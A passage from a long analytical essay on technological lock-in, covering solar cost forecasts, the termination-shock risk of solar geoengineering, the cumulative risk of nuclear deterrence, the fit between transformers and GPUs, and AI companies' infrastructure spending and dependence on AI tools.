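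The IEA expects electric cars to reach about half of global sales by 2035, and sales of combustion cars do not return to their 2017 peak in any of its scenarios.

### Forecasts of cheap solar power

Energy models have a poor record on solar costs. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6 per cent a year, and none was as high as 6 per cent. The actual fall was 15 per cent a year. Many models had included a minimum cost for solar power, and real costs soon fell below it.

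Way and colleagues instead extended past learning curves, including their irregularities, to get a range of possible costs. They estimated with 95 per cent confidence that, if the world replaces fossil fuels by about 2050, solar electricity will cost roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in that year. They then added up the cost of the whole energy system to 2070, including batteries and a bigger grid. A fast transition had about an 80 per cent chance of being cheaper than keeping fossil fuels, even before counting damage from climate change. The expected saving was about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4 per cent and $5 trillion at 5 per cent.

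The forecast shows how costs would change if people built at a certain rate, but it doesn't predict that they will. It also relies on electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen, for uses that batteries cannot serve. Electrolysers had the shortest and most erratic cost data of the four main technologies. They have disappointed so far, as costs rose in the early 2020s and developers cancelled many projects.

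Solar power and batteries have done much better since the forecast's data ended in 2020. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from roughly $60 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to $43 in 2024. Panel prices fell faster, from about 25 cents per watt in 2022 to about 10 cents in 2024. Some of that fall may not last, because Chinese manufacturers had built too many factories and were selling at a loss.

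### The warning that solar would stall

In its 2018 essay, the Breakthrough Institute warned that solar power could stagnate as nuclear power had. Almost every panel used silicon, which was approaching its theoretical efficiency limit, and Chinese manufacturers spent only about 1 per cent of their revenue on research. Each fall in the price of silicon panels made it harder for a better material to enter the market, just as light water reactors had shut out rival designs.

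The essay's second argument was that solar electricity loses value as more panels are built. Panels in one region all produce at about the same time, so each new one adds power when there is already plenty. Suppose midday electricity sells for £60 per megawatt-hour when there are few panels and £20 when there are many. A solar plant that costs £30 per megawatt-hour is profitable in the first case and loses money in the second, even if it is the cheapest source of power in the country. The essay estimated that solar power could lose more than two thirds of its value by the time it supplied a third of a region's electricity. Solar's share had already levelled off at 5 to 10 per cent in Italy, Greece, Germany and Spain.

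Solar power's share of the world's electricity rose from nearly 2 per cent in 2016 to about 7 per cent in 2024, contrary to the prediction of a stall. Growth resumed in all four countries, and by 2024 solar supplied more than a fifth of the electricity in Spain and Greece.

The essay was right that silicon would keep its position, since silicon still accounts for well over 90 per cent of panels. This lock-in has done little harm so far, because silicon panels have kept getting cheaper and more efficient. Manufacturers are also developing cells with a layer of another material, perovskite, on top of the silicon, which would let them exceed silicon's efficiency limit without abandoning their factories.

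Solar electricity has fallen in value. In Germany, it earned only about 60 per cent of the average market price in 2024, when it supplied around 15 per cent of the country's power. Batteries have helped more than the essay predicted. In California, they now store large amounts of midday solar power for use in the evening. But no large country yet gets a third of its electricity from solar panels, so the most serious part of the warning is still untested.

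### Does new energy replace old energy?

The history of energy gives the strongest reason for doubt. Coal overtook wood as the world's main fuel more than a century ago, yet people burn more wood today than they did in 1900. Oil overtook coal in the 1960s, and coal use has more than doubled since. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues that new sources have mostly added to old ones and sometimes increased the demand for them, as when coal mines needed huge amounts of timber to hold up their tunnels. On this view, solar panels will add to the world's energy supply rather than replace fossil fuels.

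Fossil fuel use kept growing as solar power spread, partly because solar started from a small base. If solar supplies 2 per cent of the world's electricity and grows by 30 per cent a year, it adds 0.6 per cent to the total supply. Demand for electricity has been growing by about 3 per cent a year, so fossil fuels have to provide much of the rest of the increase. When solar reaches 10 per cent, the same growth rate adds 3 per cent and covers the whole increase. A new source that will eventually replace an old one therefore looks at first as if it is only adding to the supply, and nobody could tell from the record up to about 2020 whether solar would replace fossil fuels.

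Ember, an energy think tank, found that global electricity demand rose by 369 terawatt-hours in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier. Solar output rose by 306 terawatt-hours and wind output by 97, so together they more than covered the increase, and fossil generation fell slightly. In China, which burns more than half of the world's coal, coal power fell by 1 to 2 per cent over the whole of 2025 even though electricity demand grew.

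This is replacement, but only barely and only in electricity. China's total coal emissions are still on course to rise slightly in 2026, partly because its chemical industry is using more coal. Electric cars saved 1.2 million barrels of oil a day in 2025, little more than 1 per cent of world consumption. It is unclear whether global fossil emissions have fallen this year. The objection no longer describes new power generation very well, but it still applies to most other energy use.

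Cheap clean energy may also make fossil fuels cheaper. As demand for oil and coal falls, the producers with the highest costs close first, and the rest can sell at a lower price to the remaining buyers. Way and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic forecasters, accept that governments that want to eliminate fossil fuels will still need policies to discourage their use.

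## Solar geoengineering and nuclear deterrence: protections that are dangerous to interrupt

If fossil fuel use falls too slowly, governments may try to cool the planet directly through solar geoengineering, which reflects a small part of the sun's light back into space to offset the warming from greenhouse gases. This would reduce harm while it continued, but stopping it suddenly could be very dangerous. Nuclear deterrence, in which states avoid war for fear of nuclear retaliation, raises a similar problem. It may make major wars rarer, but if it failed, the resulting war would be far worse.

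The drained land of the western Netherlands is an example of this kind of treadmill. Pumps have kept the peat soil dry for centuries, but peat sinks as it dries. The land is now lower than when the pumping began, so a long pump failure would do more damage than it would have then.

### Why the particles need constant renewal

The most widely discussed method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would release reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, into the stratosphere, the layer of air above most weather. Large volcanic eruptions have a similar effect. Sulphur from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or two.

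The particles gradually fall out of the stratosphere. In *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, Parker and Irvine (2018) assume, from observations of volcanic eruptions, that the particles have an "e-folding time" of about one year, which means that 37 per cent remain after a year. About 92 per cent remain after a month, half after eight months and 14 per cent after two years. To keep the cooling steady, aircraft would have to release about as much material each year as the stratosphere already held. If carbon dioxide kept building up, they would have to release more each year to keep the temperature constant.

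Solar geoengineering would be cheap by the standards of climate policy. Parker and Irvine assume that a very large programme would cost $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run. Removing carbon dioxide costs far more. The website Skeptical Science estimates that reversing even 0.1°C of warming this way would cost tens of trillions of dollars. At Parker and Irvine's annual running cost, $20 trillion would pay for 1,600 years of injections, but these would not stop carbon dioxide from making the oceans more acidic. Skeptical Science's main concern is therefore that cheap cooling could make people complacent about cutting emissions, until stopping the injections became too dangerous.

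### What happens after a sudden stop

Termination shock is the rapid warming that follows a sudden end to solar geoengineering that had been masking greenhouse warming. Temperatures rise towards the level they would have reached without geoengineering, so the speed of the warming causes much of the extra harm. Farmers, for example, might struggle to choose crops because the suitable ones would keep changing. Luhn's *Termination shock could make the cost of climate damage even higher* reports on a study that counts damage from the speed of warming as well as from the total.

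In climate models, an abrupt change in the amount of heat the planet retains produces about a quarter of the eventual temperature change within a year, half within ten years and three quarters within a century. The table applies these fractions to different amounts of masked warming. The last column uses Parker and Irvine's suggested limit for a gradual phase-out, 0.2°C per decade.

| Cooling when the injections stop | Extra warming in the next ten years | Time needed for a gradual phase-out |
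|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.05°C | 5 years |
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |

For comparison, warming peaks at about 0.2°C per decade in an optimistic emissions scenario and about 0.5°C per decade in a very pessimistic one. The middle column assumes that the injections stop completely and never resume, and any warming from new emissions comes on top. (The rise would start a little more slowly than these figures imply, because the remaining particles would go on reflecting light for some months.)

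Most modelling studies assume something close to the worst case, in which geoengineering offsets the warming from many decades of high emissions and then stops abruptly. Parker and Irvine conclude that geoengineering could be stopped, contrary to a common claim. A programme that cools the world by a few tenths of a degree could end suddenly without a severe shock, and a larger one could end slowly.

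But phasing out the injections slowly could take several generations. According to CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026), four climate scientists wrote in The Guardian in June that the injections would have to continue for a century or more. Carbon dioxide keeps the planet warm for many centuries, so the lasting effects of emissions would lock society into continuing the injections.

### Could a cooling programme survive a disaster?

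Parker and Irvine argue that termination shock is much less likely than most writers assume. Temperatures would take months to rise appreciably after an interruption, and SRM360's *Termination shock*, a graphic based on modelling from 2024, likewise indicates that a restart within a few months would avoid the rapid warming. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, so terrorists would find it hard to disable them all. Any capable country that kept spare aircraft could take over.

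Cost would rarely force a programme to stop either. Even if the programme cost $50 billion in its first year, the world economy would have to shrink by more than 90 per cent before that exceeded 1 per cent of the combined output of the 20 largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21 per cent. Politicians who opposed geoengineering could end their own country's part in it, but to end the programme altogether they would also have to stop every other capable country from continuing. Most opponents would probably prefer a gradual phase-out to a sudden stop anyway.

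Parker and Irvine acknowledge that if no country can end the programme alone, a poor region that suffers droughts because of it may be unable to stop it. The spare capacity that protects against termination shock would therefore also make geoengineering harder to abandon.

Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, are less confident. They call termination shock a latent risk, one that lies dormant until something else goes wrong. Spare aircraft in another country would be little use after a disaster that affected every country. A solar storm as strong as the one in 1859 could leave power grids, satellites and aircraft electronics around the world damaged for months or even years. After a nuclear war, smoke from burning cities would first make the planet much colder. Once the smoke and the geoengineering particles had cleared, the survivors could face rapid warming.

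Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year. If that figure were right and never changed, the chance of such a war during a 50-year phase-out would be about 36 per cent, though a war towards the end would cause a smaller shock. Estimates of the chance of an extreme solar storm range from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent over roughly a decade. That implies a chance of 2 to 68 per cent over 50 years, a range too wide to help much with planning.

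They also doubt that governments would restart the injections just because they could afford to. During the Covid pandemic, economists estimated that three billion extra vaccine doses would bring benefits worth $17.4 trillion for at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. The comparison is imperfect because much of the benefit of extra doses would have gone to people abroad, whereas a large country that restarted the cooling would protect itself too.

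The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Tang and Kemp accept that a small, well-coordinated programme would carry negligible risk, and that only an enormous disaster could cause a severe termination shock. The papers disagree mostly about how people would use the technology. Parker and Irvine describe a system that sensible governments could build, while Tang and Kemp expect governments to turn to geoengineering in an emergency, when warming is already extreme and cooperation has broken down. Tang and Kemp's expectation seems at least as plausible, because a government with milder problems would have less reason to take the risk.

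### Research, companies and bans in 2026

Nobody depends on solar geoengineering yet. The world has not decided whether to use it (Kushnir, 2026, *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*), so governments can still decline it with little disruption.

Scientists avoid the subject of solar geoengineering less than they used to. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people attended a summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik in October. A few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call for a Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which would include an end to public funding for research. Harvard dropped a small stratospheric experiment in 2024 after years of controversy. A British government agency is running a £56.8 million research programme that includes a few small outdoor tests.

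Companies have also entered the field. *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026) describes an Israeli-American start-up that is developing its own particles and wants governments as customers. Stardust says it is doing research and development, not deployment. Make Sunsets, a much smaller American company, already releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "Cooling Credits".

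Parker and Irvine's argument that termination shock is avoidable relies on many countries being able to take over the injections. That would be harder if one company owned the particles and the know-how, and national rivalry could also make it harder. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, warns that states and companies increasingly seek a strategic advantage from geoengineering while rules lag behind. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offers four scenarios for 2036 that policymakers can use to test possible rules.

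Some American states have tried to ban solar geoengineering. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* counts 70 bills in 29 states in the latest legislative session, one of which became law. Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have bans in force. The federation opposes such laws and blames them largely on the false belief that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. A state ban can stop local experiments but not the effects of particles released elsewhere, because winds spread the particles around the world.

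### How nuclear weapons became locked in

A dangerous form of protection can persist once states rely on it, as nuclear weapons have. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, explains their persistence in two steps.

Reliance on nuclear deterrence began with disagreement about the threat. After the first atomic bombs, leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, and some wanted a world government. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised the danger, armed forces and alliances had come to rely on the weapons, as the Collingridge dilemma would suggest.

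The article then explains why states kept their nuclear weapons. The weapons give a government some protection from war now. Deterrence will probably not fail during any one leader's term, and much of the harm from a failure would fall on other countries and later generations. Each new government has the same reasons to keep the weapons, until a war eventually happens.

This doesn't require anyone to be deliberately selfish. In surveys, many Americans and Russians have said nuclear war has a sizeable chance of killing them, but most do not name it among their country's biggest problems. The sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and felt they could do nothing about it.

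### How a small yearly risk adds up

If deterrence has a chance p of failing each year, the chance that it fails at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 0.5 per cent a year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39 per cent.

| Chance of failure each year | Over 5 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years | Over 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 10% | 26% |
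| 0.5% | 2.5% | 14% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

A leader who expects to spend five years in office may reasonably consider even the risk in the bottom row small, but a child born today has much more to fear from it.

The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year and does not depend on what happened before. The real risk varies, and was clearly much higher than usual during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. It may be rising now. Rethinking Security's *The three myths that drive the UK's nuclear juggernaut* (2026) warns that hypersonic missiles cut decision time from 30 minutes to a few, and that AI could misread early warning data. It concludes that deterrence is bound to fail eventually.

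That conclusion holds if the yearly risk never falls below some minimum, but not if it keeps shrinking fast enough. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every 20 years, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is only about a quarter.

We cannot tell how large the risk of nuclear war is from the fact that none has occurred since 1945. If the risk had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 44 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without another use of nuclear weapons in war.

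### Has deterrence been worth the risk?

Defenders of deterrence reply that it has prevented wars. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before 1945 and none in the 81 years since. Other things changed too, including trade, alliances and the memory of those wars, so it is hard to say how much nuclear weapons contributed.

Even on a generous estimate of the wars it prevents, it is uncertain whether nuclear deterrence saves lives overall. If nuclear weapons prevent one war per century as deadly as the Second World War, which killed roughly 70 million people, they save an average of 700,000 lives a year. If the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1 per cent, deterrence saves lives overall only if such a war would kill fewer than 700 million people on average. At 1 per cent, the limit is 70 million. A limited exchange might stay below these figures, but a full-scale war followed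 by worldwide famine could kill billions.

A different reply is that nuclear weapons are less locked in than they look. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986, 17,000 in 2014 and 12,000 in recent years. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal, and Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. States can evidently reverse a build-up when relations improve. But no state with a large arsenal of its own has given up all its nuclear weapons, and a war with a few hundred warheads could still cause severe cooling and crop failures. The reductions probably lowered the worst possible death toll more than the yearly chance of war.

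Common Dreams' *Not stuck with nuclear weapons* argues that people stop using a technology once it is no longer useful, so nobody needs to uninvent the bomb. The THORP reprocessing plant casts doubt on this, since it opened after losing its original purpose. More importantly, nuclear-armed states still think their weapons are useful. Campaigners would have to change that belief, or offer another form of security, before the weapons could fall out of use.

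### Applying the argument to geoengineering and AI

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* extends its argument to solar geoengineering. Governments that used aerosol injections while continuing to emit greenhouse gases would replace a serious, steady harm with a rarer but much worse one. They would soon enjoy lower temperatures, while most of the danger of an interruption would fall on later generations. In any given year, that danger might seem small enough for them to continue both the injections and the emissions.

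Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, asks whether it could ever be right to use a technology that could greatly improve human life but might also destroy civilisation. Doing without geoengineering could be terrible too. In some high-warming scenarios, heat and humidity across much of the world's land would at times be too high for people to cool themselves by sweating.

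Baum thinks it plausible, however, that civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not a termination shock on top of another catastrophe. In that case, Baum suggests, it may be best to do without geoengineering, no matter how painful the warming or how unlikely the shock. This puts the survival of civilisation ahead of almost any amount of present suffering, a priority many people would reject. Baum also cites estimates that the yearly chance of nuclear war is 0.1 to 1 per cent, and calls such a war virtually certain over hundreds or thousands of years. At 0.1 per cent, though, the world would have a 74 per cent chance of avoiding one for 300 years.

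Cutting emissions eases the dilemma whichever view one takes, because it reduces both the warming people would suffer without geoengineering and the warming geoengineering would have to mask.

Baum applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence, AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. Suppose launching it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60 per cent chance of dying out from other causes. If survival is the only consideration, launching it is the better choice. These invented figures illustrate why people in desperate circumstances might accept an enormous risk.

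The 2026 article extends its argument to AI only tentatively, because AI may pose a different kind of risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world remains in a dangerous condition, from a transition risk, which arises once, in moving from one condition to another. Nuclear deterrence and geoengineering carry state risks. Many writers treat very advanced AI as a transition risk, since the danger would largely pass if developers learned to make such systems reliably pursue what people want.

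If each new system brings new ways to fail, or if a solution for one does not work for the next, the risk would accumulate as it does with deterrence. Competing companies might then accept one small risk after another. Researchers can at least base estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war on decades of false alarms and crises, but no comparable record exists for AI systems more capable than people.

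## AI chips, model designs and data centres

There is much better evidence about how committed companies are to present AI systems. Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, and they run on chips that specialise in the arithmetic it needs. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on these chips and the buildings and power supplies for them.

### Why transformers and graphics chips suit each other

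A language model predicts the next piece of a text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In a transformer, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017, a step called attention then compares each token with the earlier ones and adds information from the most relevant. In "the nurse thanked the driver because he had waited", for example, the numbers for "he" can take on information from "driver". The model repeats such steps through dozens of layers.

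Most of this work is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. Multiplying two n × n grids requires about 2n³ additions and multiplications but has only 2n² input numbers, or n operations per input. If n is 4,000, the chip can do 4,000 operations for every number it fetches from memory. This helps greatly because fetching a number takes much longer than doing arithmetic on it.

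An ordinary processor, or CPU, is good at following complicated instructions one after another. A graphics processor, or GPU, performs the same simple operation on thousands of numbers at once, which suits video games and matrix multiplication. Recurrent networks, which came before transformers, read text one token at a time and so left much of a GPU idle. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens in a passage together. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the switch to transformers as a huge improvement that increases with model size.

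Software strengthens the match between GPUs and transformers. In 2007 the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which lets programmers use its GPUs for general calculations, and engineers have since written large libraries of finely tuned CUDA code. Researchers working with a standard transformer can use this code immediately, while those with an unusual design may have to write their own. A rival chipmaker has to supply equivalent software.

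### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is neural networks, the family of methods that includes transformers. Researchers had most of the necessary mathematics by the end of the 1980s, but CPUs handled matrix multiplication badly and demand for specialised chips was too low to make them profitable. In the 2000s researchers began using GPUs, which video games had already made cheap, much as makers of electric cars later used laptop batteries. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

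Hooker warned that newer, more specialised chips would make unusual ideas even more expensive to try. Developing a chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two to three years, and it made economic sense only if the intended use would last more than three years. Chipmakers therefore designed for methods that companies already used. Capsule networks, for example, which were meant to be better at recognising rotated objects, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's own AI chips.

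The capsule network shows that hardware can hold back a rival model design. As with heavy water reactors, though, nobody knows whether it would have been better with equal investment. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) also points out that researchers can influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps to create a market for them.

### Rival chips and rival designs

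Companies have since tried other chips on a very large scale. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, while Anthropic uses TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs. Google now also sells TPU systems to other companies, and *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google's explanation that buying inventory for these sales reduced its cash flow. The transformer is therefore not tied to Nvidia. But the rival chips also specialise in matrix multiplication, so they give buyers a choice of supplier without making unusual designs much cheaper to test. A start-up called Etched has specialised further, designing a chip that runs only transformers.

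The best-known challenger to the transformer is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023. A transformer's attention layers compare every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples their work. Mamba keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it with each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. In 2024 Nvidia researchers trained models of both kinds with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Mamba matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse when it had to copy details from earlier in the text, as expected if a fixed-size summary loses information. A hybrid that kept a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

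Results with larger models are mixed. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from 2025, replaced ordinary attention with a method that needs less computation in three quarters of its layers. MiniMax, another Chinese company, had also used a hybrid but returned to full attention for its M2 model that October. Its engineers said that hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests, but that larger hybrids were weaker at multi-step reasoning and the software for hybrids was less mature. The first reason suggests that attention is dominant because it works better, while the second is the kind of obstacle Hooker described.

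Dao and Gu had to adapt Mamba to GPUs. In 2024, they changed its mathematics so that it could use the chips' matrix multiplication units, which made its core calculation two to eight times faster.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the concern that hardware optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which drafts a whole passage and then refines it. This concern looks exaggerated so far, as the start-up Inception reported in 2025 that its diffusion models could write more than 1,000 tokens per second on ordinary Nvidia GPUs. However, most text diffusion models contain a transformer, so their success is weak evidence of how a completely different network would fare.

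Replacing the transformer with a design such as Mamba would also not necessarily make AI easier to understand or control. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most methods in modern AI use the results of one process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. He calls this process less interpretable than ordinary software, and Mamba models go through it too.

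### How long the equipment lasts

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Chang (2026) reports in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that this is nearly three times the level of two years ago. Most of the growth is for AI, though some of the money goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. Fitzgerald thinks the total will probably reach $1 trillion in 2027.

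The companies now find it harder to pay for all this from their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. In the third quarter Google's parent, Alphabet, invested 121 per cent of the cash its business generated. It also borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes and sold $12.4 billion of stock (Rijo 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo 2026) reports that Alphabet's commitments to future purchases, leases and other obligations total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031.

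These sums pay for assets with very different useful lives. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went on data centres, with useful lives of 7 to 40 years. The table is based on assumed lives of 20 years for a building and 30 years for a gas plant, with value declining evenly.

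| Equipment | Value left after 3 years | After 6 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking | 50% | none | none |
| Data-centre building | 85% | 70% | 25% |
| Gas power station | 90% | 80% | 50% |

If a company spent $100 billion in Alphabet's proportions, about $62 billion of value would remain after three years and $25 billion after six.

The six-year lifespan assumed for AI chips is an accounting estimate, and some investors think it is too long. Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market, argued in 2025 that AI chips are out of date after two or three years. That year, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development.

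An out-of-date chip can still be worth running, just as an old coal plant can. An Nvidia H100 with its share of the cooling uses a little over 1 kilowatt, so at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 10 cents an hour. In 2025 customers paid around $2 an hour to rent one. The purchase price is a sunk cost, so the owner has a reason to keep the chip running until the rent falls close to the running cost. The owner has more reason to replace it if the site cannot get more electricity, because a newer chip could do several times as much work with the same power.

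A company that stopped buying chips would therefore be free of most of them within several years. This puts companies on a treadmill, since they have to keep buying chips to maintain their capacity, even if they don't try to build better models. If Alphabet's proportions are typical, the four companies will spend about $475 billion on servers and networking this year, and replacing that equipment every six years would cost nearly $80 billion a year.

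Power stations last much longer than AI chips. In August 2025 Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants with a total capacity of about 2,260 megawatts, which the utility Entergy planned mainly to serve a new Meta data centre. Meta agreed to pay for 15 years, but gas plants commonly run for 30 or more. At 70 per cent of full output, these would emit about 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 150 million tonnes over 30 years, half of it after Meta's contract ended. Consumer groups objected that other customers might then have to pay for the plants. Meta's lease on the data centre initially runs for only four years, although the company has guaranteed part of the site's value to investors for much longer.

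Louisiana is part of a wider pattern. In January 2026 Global Energy Monitor reported that more than a third of the gas capacity under development in the United States would power data centres directly. Developers may never build some of it, and a few sites use turbines that their owners can take away. Technology companies have also signed contracts for nuclear power, but gas plants are usually quicker to build.

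The longest-lasting equipment is also the least specific to AI. If Meta left Louisiana, Entergy could sell the electricity from its gas plants to homes and factories, so the plants commit the state to burning gas more than they commit anyone to AI. Advanced AI chips have few other uses that would justify their price, but they wear out or become obsolete fairly soon. Contracts and debts, which also bound companies at the THORP reprocessing plant, may bind them for longer than the chips do. Lenders, utilities and towns that receive taxes from data centres will also want the sites to keep operating.

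### How better algorithms reduce dependence on particular hardware

Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released this year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) points out that this leaves open whether Anthropic's largest models used more.

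An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The number of chips needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days is therefore

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

Many companies could assemble that many chips. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably have less than half of the world's AI computing power.

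The number of chips needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve, but researchers disagree about how quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the computing needed fell threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For 2023 to 2025, it estimates a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after the initial training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold a year.

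| Fall in computing needed each year | H100s needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10,700 | 3,600 |
| 6-fold | 5,300 | 900 |
| 16-fold | 2,000 | 125 |
| 60-fold | 530 | 9 |

The bottom rows are doubtful. In a discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic objected that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient algorithms. But even at the slowest rate, a developer could match today's model in two years with a ninth of the chips, so no particular stock of hardware would stay indispensable for long.

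These estimates cover models from 2025 or earlier, and progress may have sped up since. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the error OpenAI's models make when predicting unseen text has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Larger training runs could also have contributed, so this change does not measure algorithmic progress alone.

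Many of the improvements would probably carry over to a different model design. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. Good data should help a Mamba model as well as a transformer. Other gains come after the initial training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

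Algorithms do not fully free developers from hardware, because many work best at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Scale dependence also makes the transformer harder to replace, because a small trial may miss a new design's strengths or, as MiniMax found, its weaknesses. Somebody has to pay for a large trial to find them, as with a new type of reactor.

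As algorithms improved, companies nearly tripled their spending instead of buying fewer chips, because they wanted more capable models and had more customers to serve. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### Changing supplier and giving up AI

Customers can change AI suppliers fairly easily. Many suppliers accept requests in the same format, so a programmer may need to edit only a few lines to try another model, although the firm then has to test its instructions and tools again. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in mid-2025 that only 11 per cent of businesses had switched supplier in the past year. Yet by its estimate, OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had fallen from 50 to 25 per cent since 2023, while Anthropic's had risen from 12 to 32 per cent. In a growing market, new spending can change suppliers'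 shares quickly even if most existing customers keep their supplier.

Anthropic itself is less flexible, because its customers can leave much faster than it can get out of its data centre commitments. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), an article on the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, lists enormous commitments to pay for infrastructure and large customers with volatile business as risks to the company's stability.

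Some individual users are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested and the company restored it for paying customers within days. By the time OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, only about 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day.

Giving up AI altogether would be much harder for some firms. The filing shows that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to the Chinese financial news report *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (金融界, 2026). More code does not mean proportionally more useful work, but Anthropic could not write this much by hand with its present staff. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports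 that the company also had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August.

Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes Claude and can use it more freely than anyone else. An ordinary software firm that relied on Claude as heavily could switch to a rival's model but would still depend on AI. Easy switching may even deepen that dependence, because a firm that does not fear being trapped by one supplier has less reason to stay able to work without AI.

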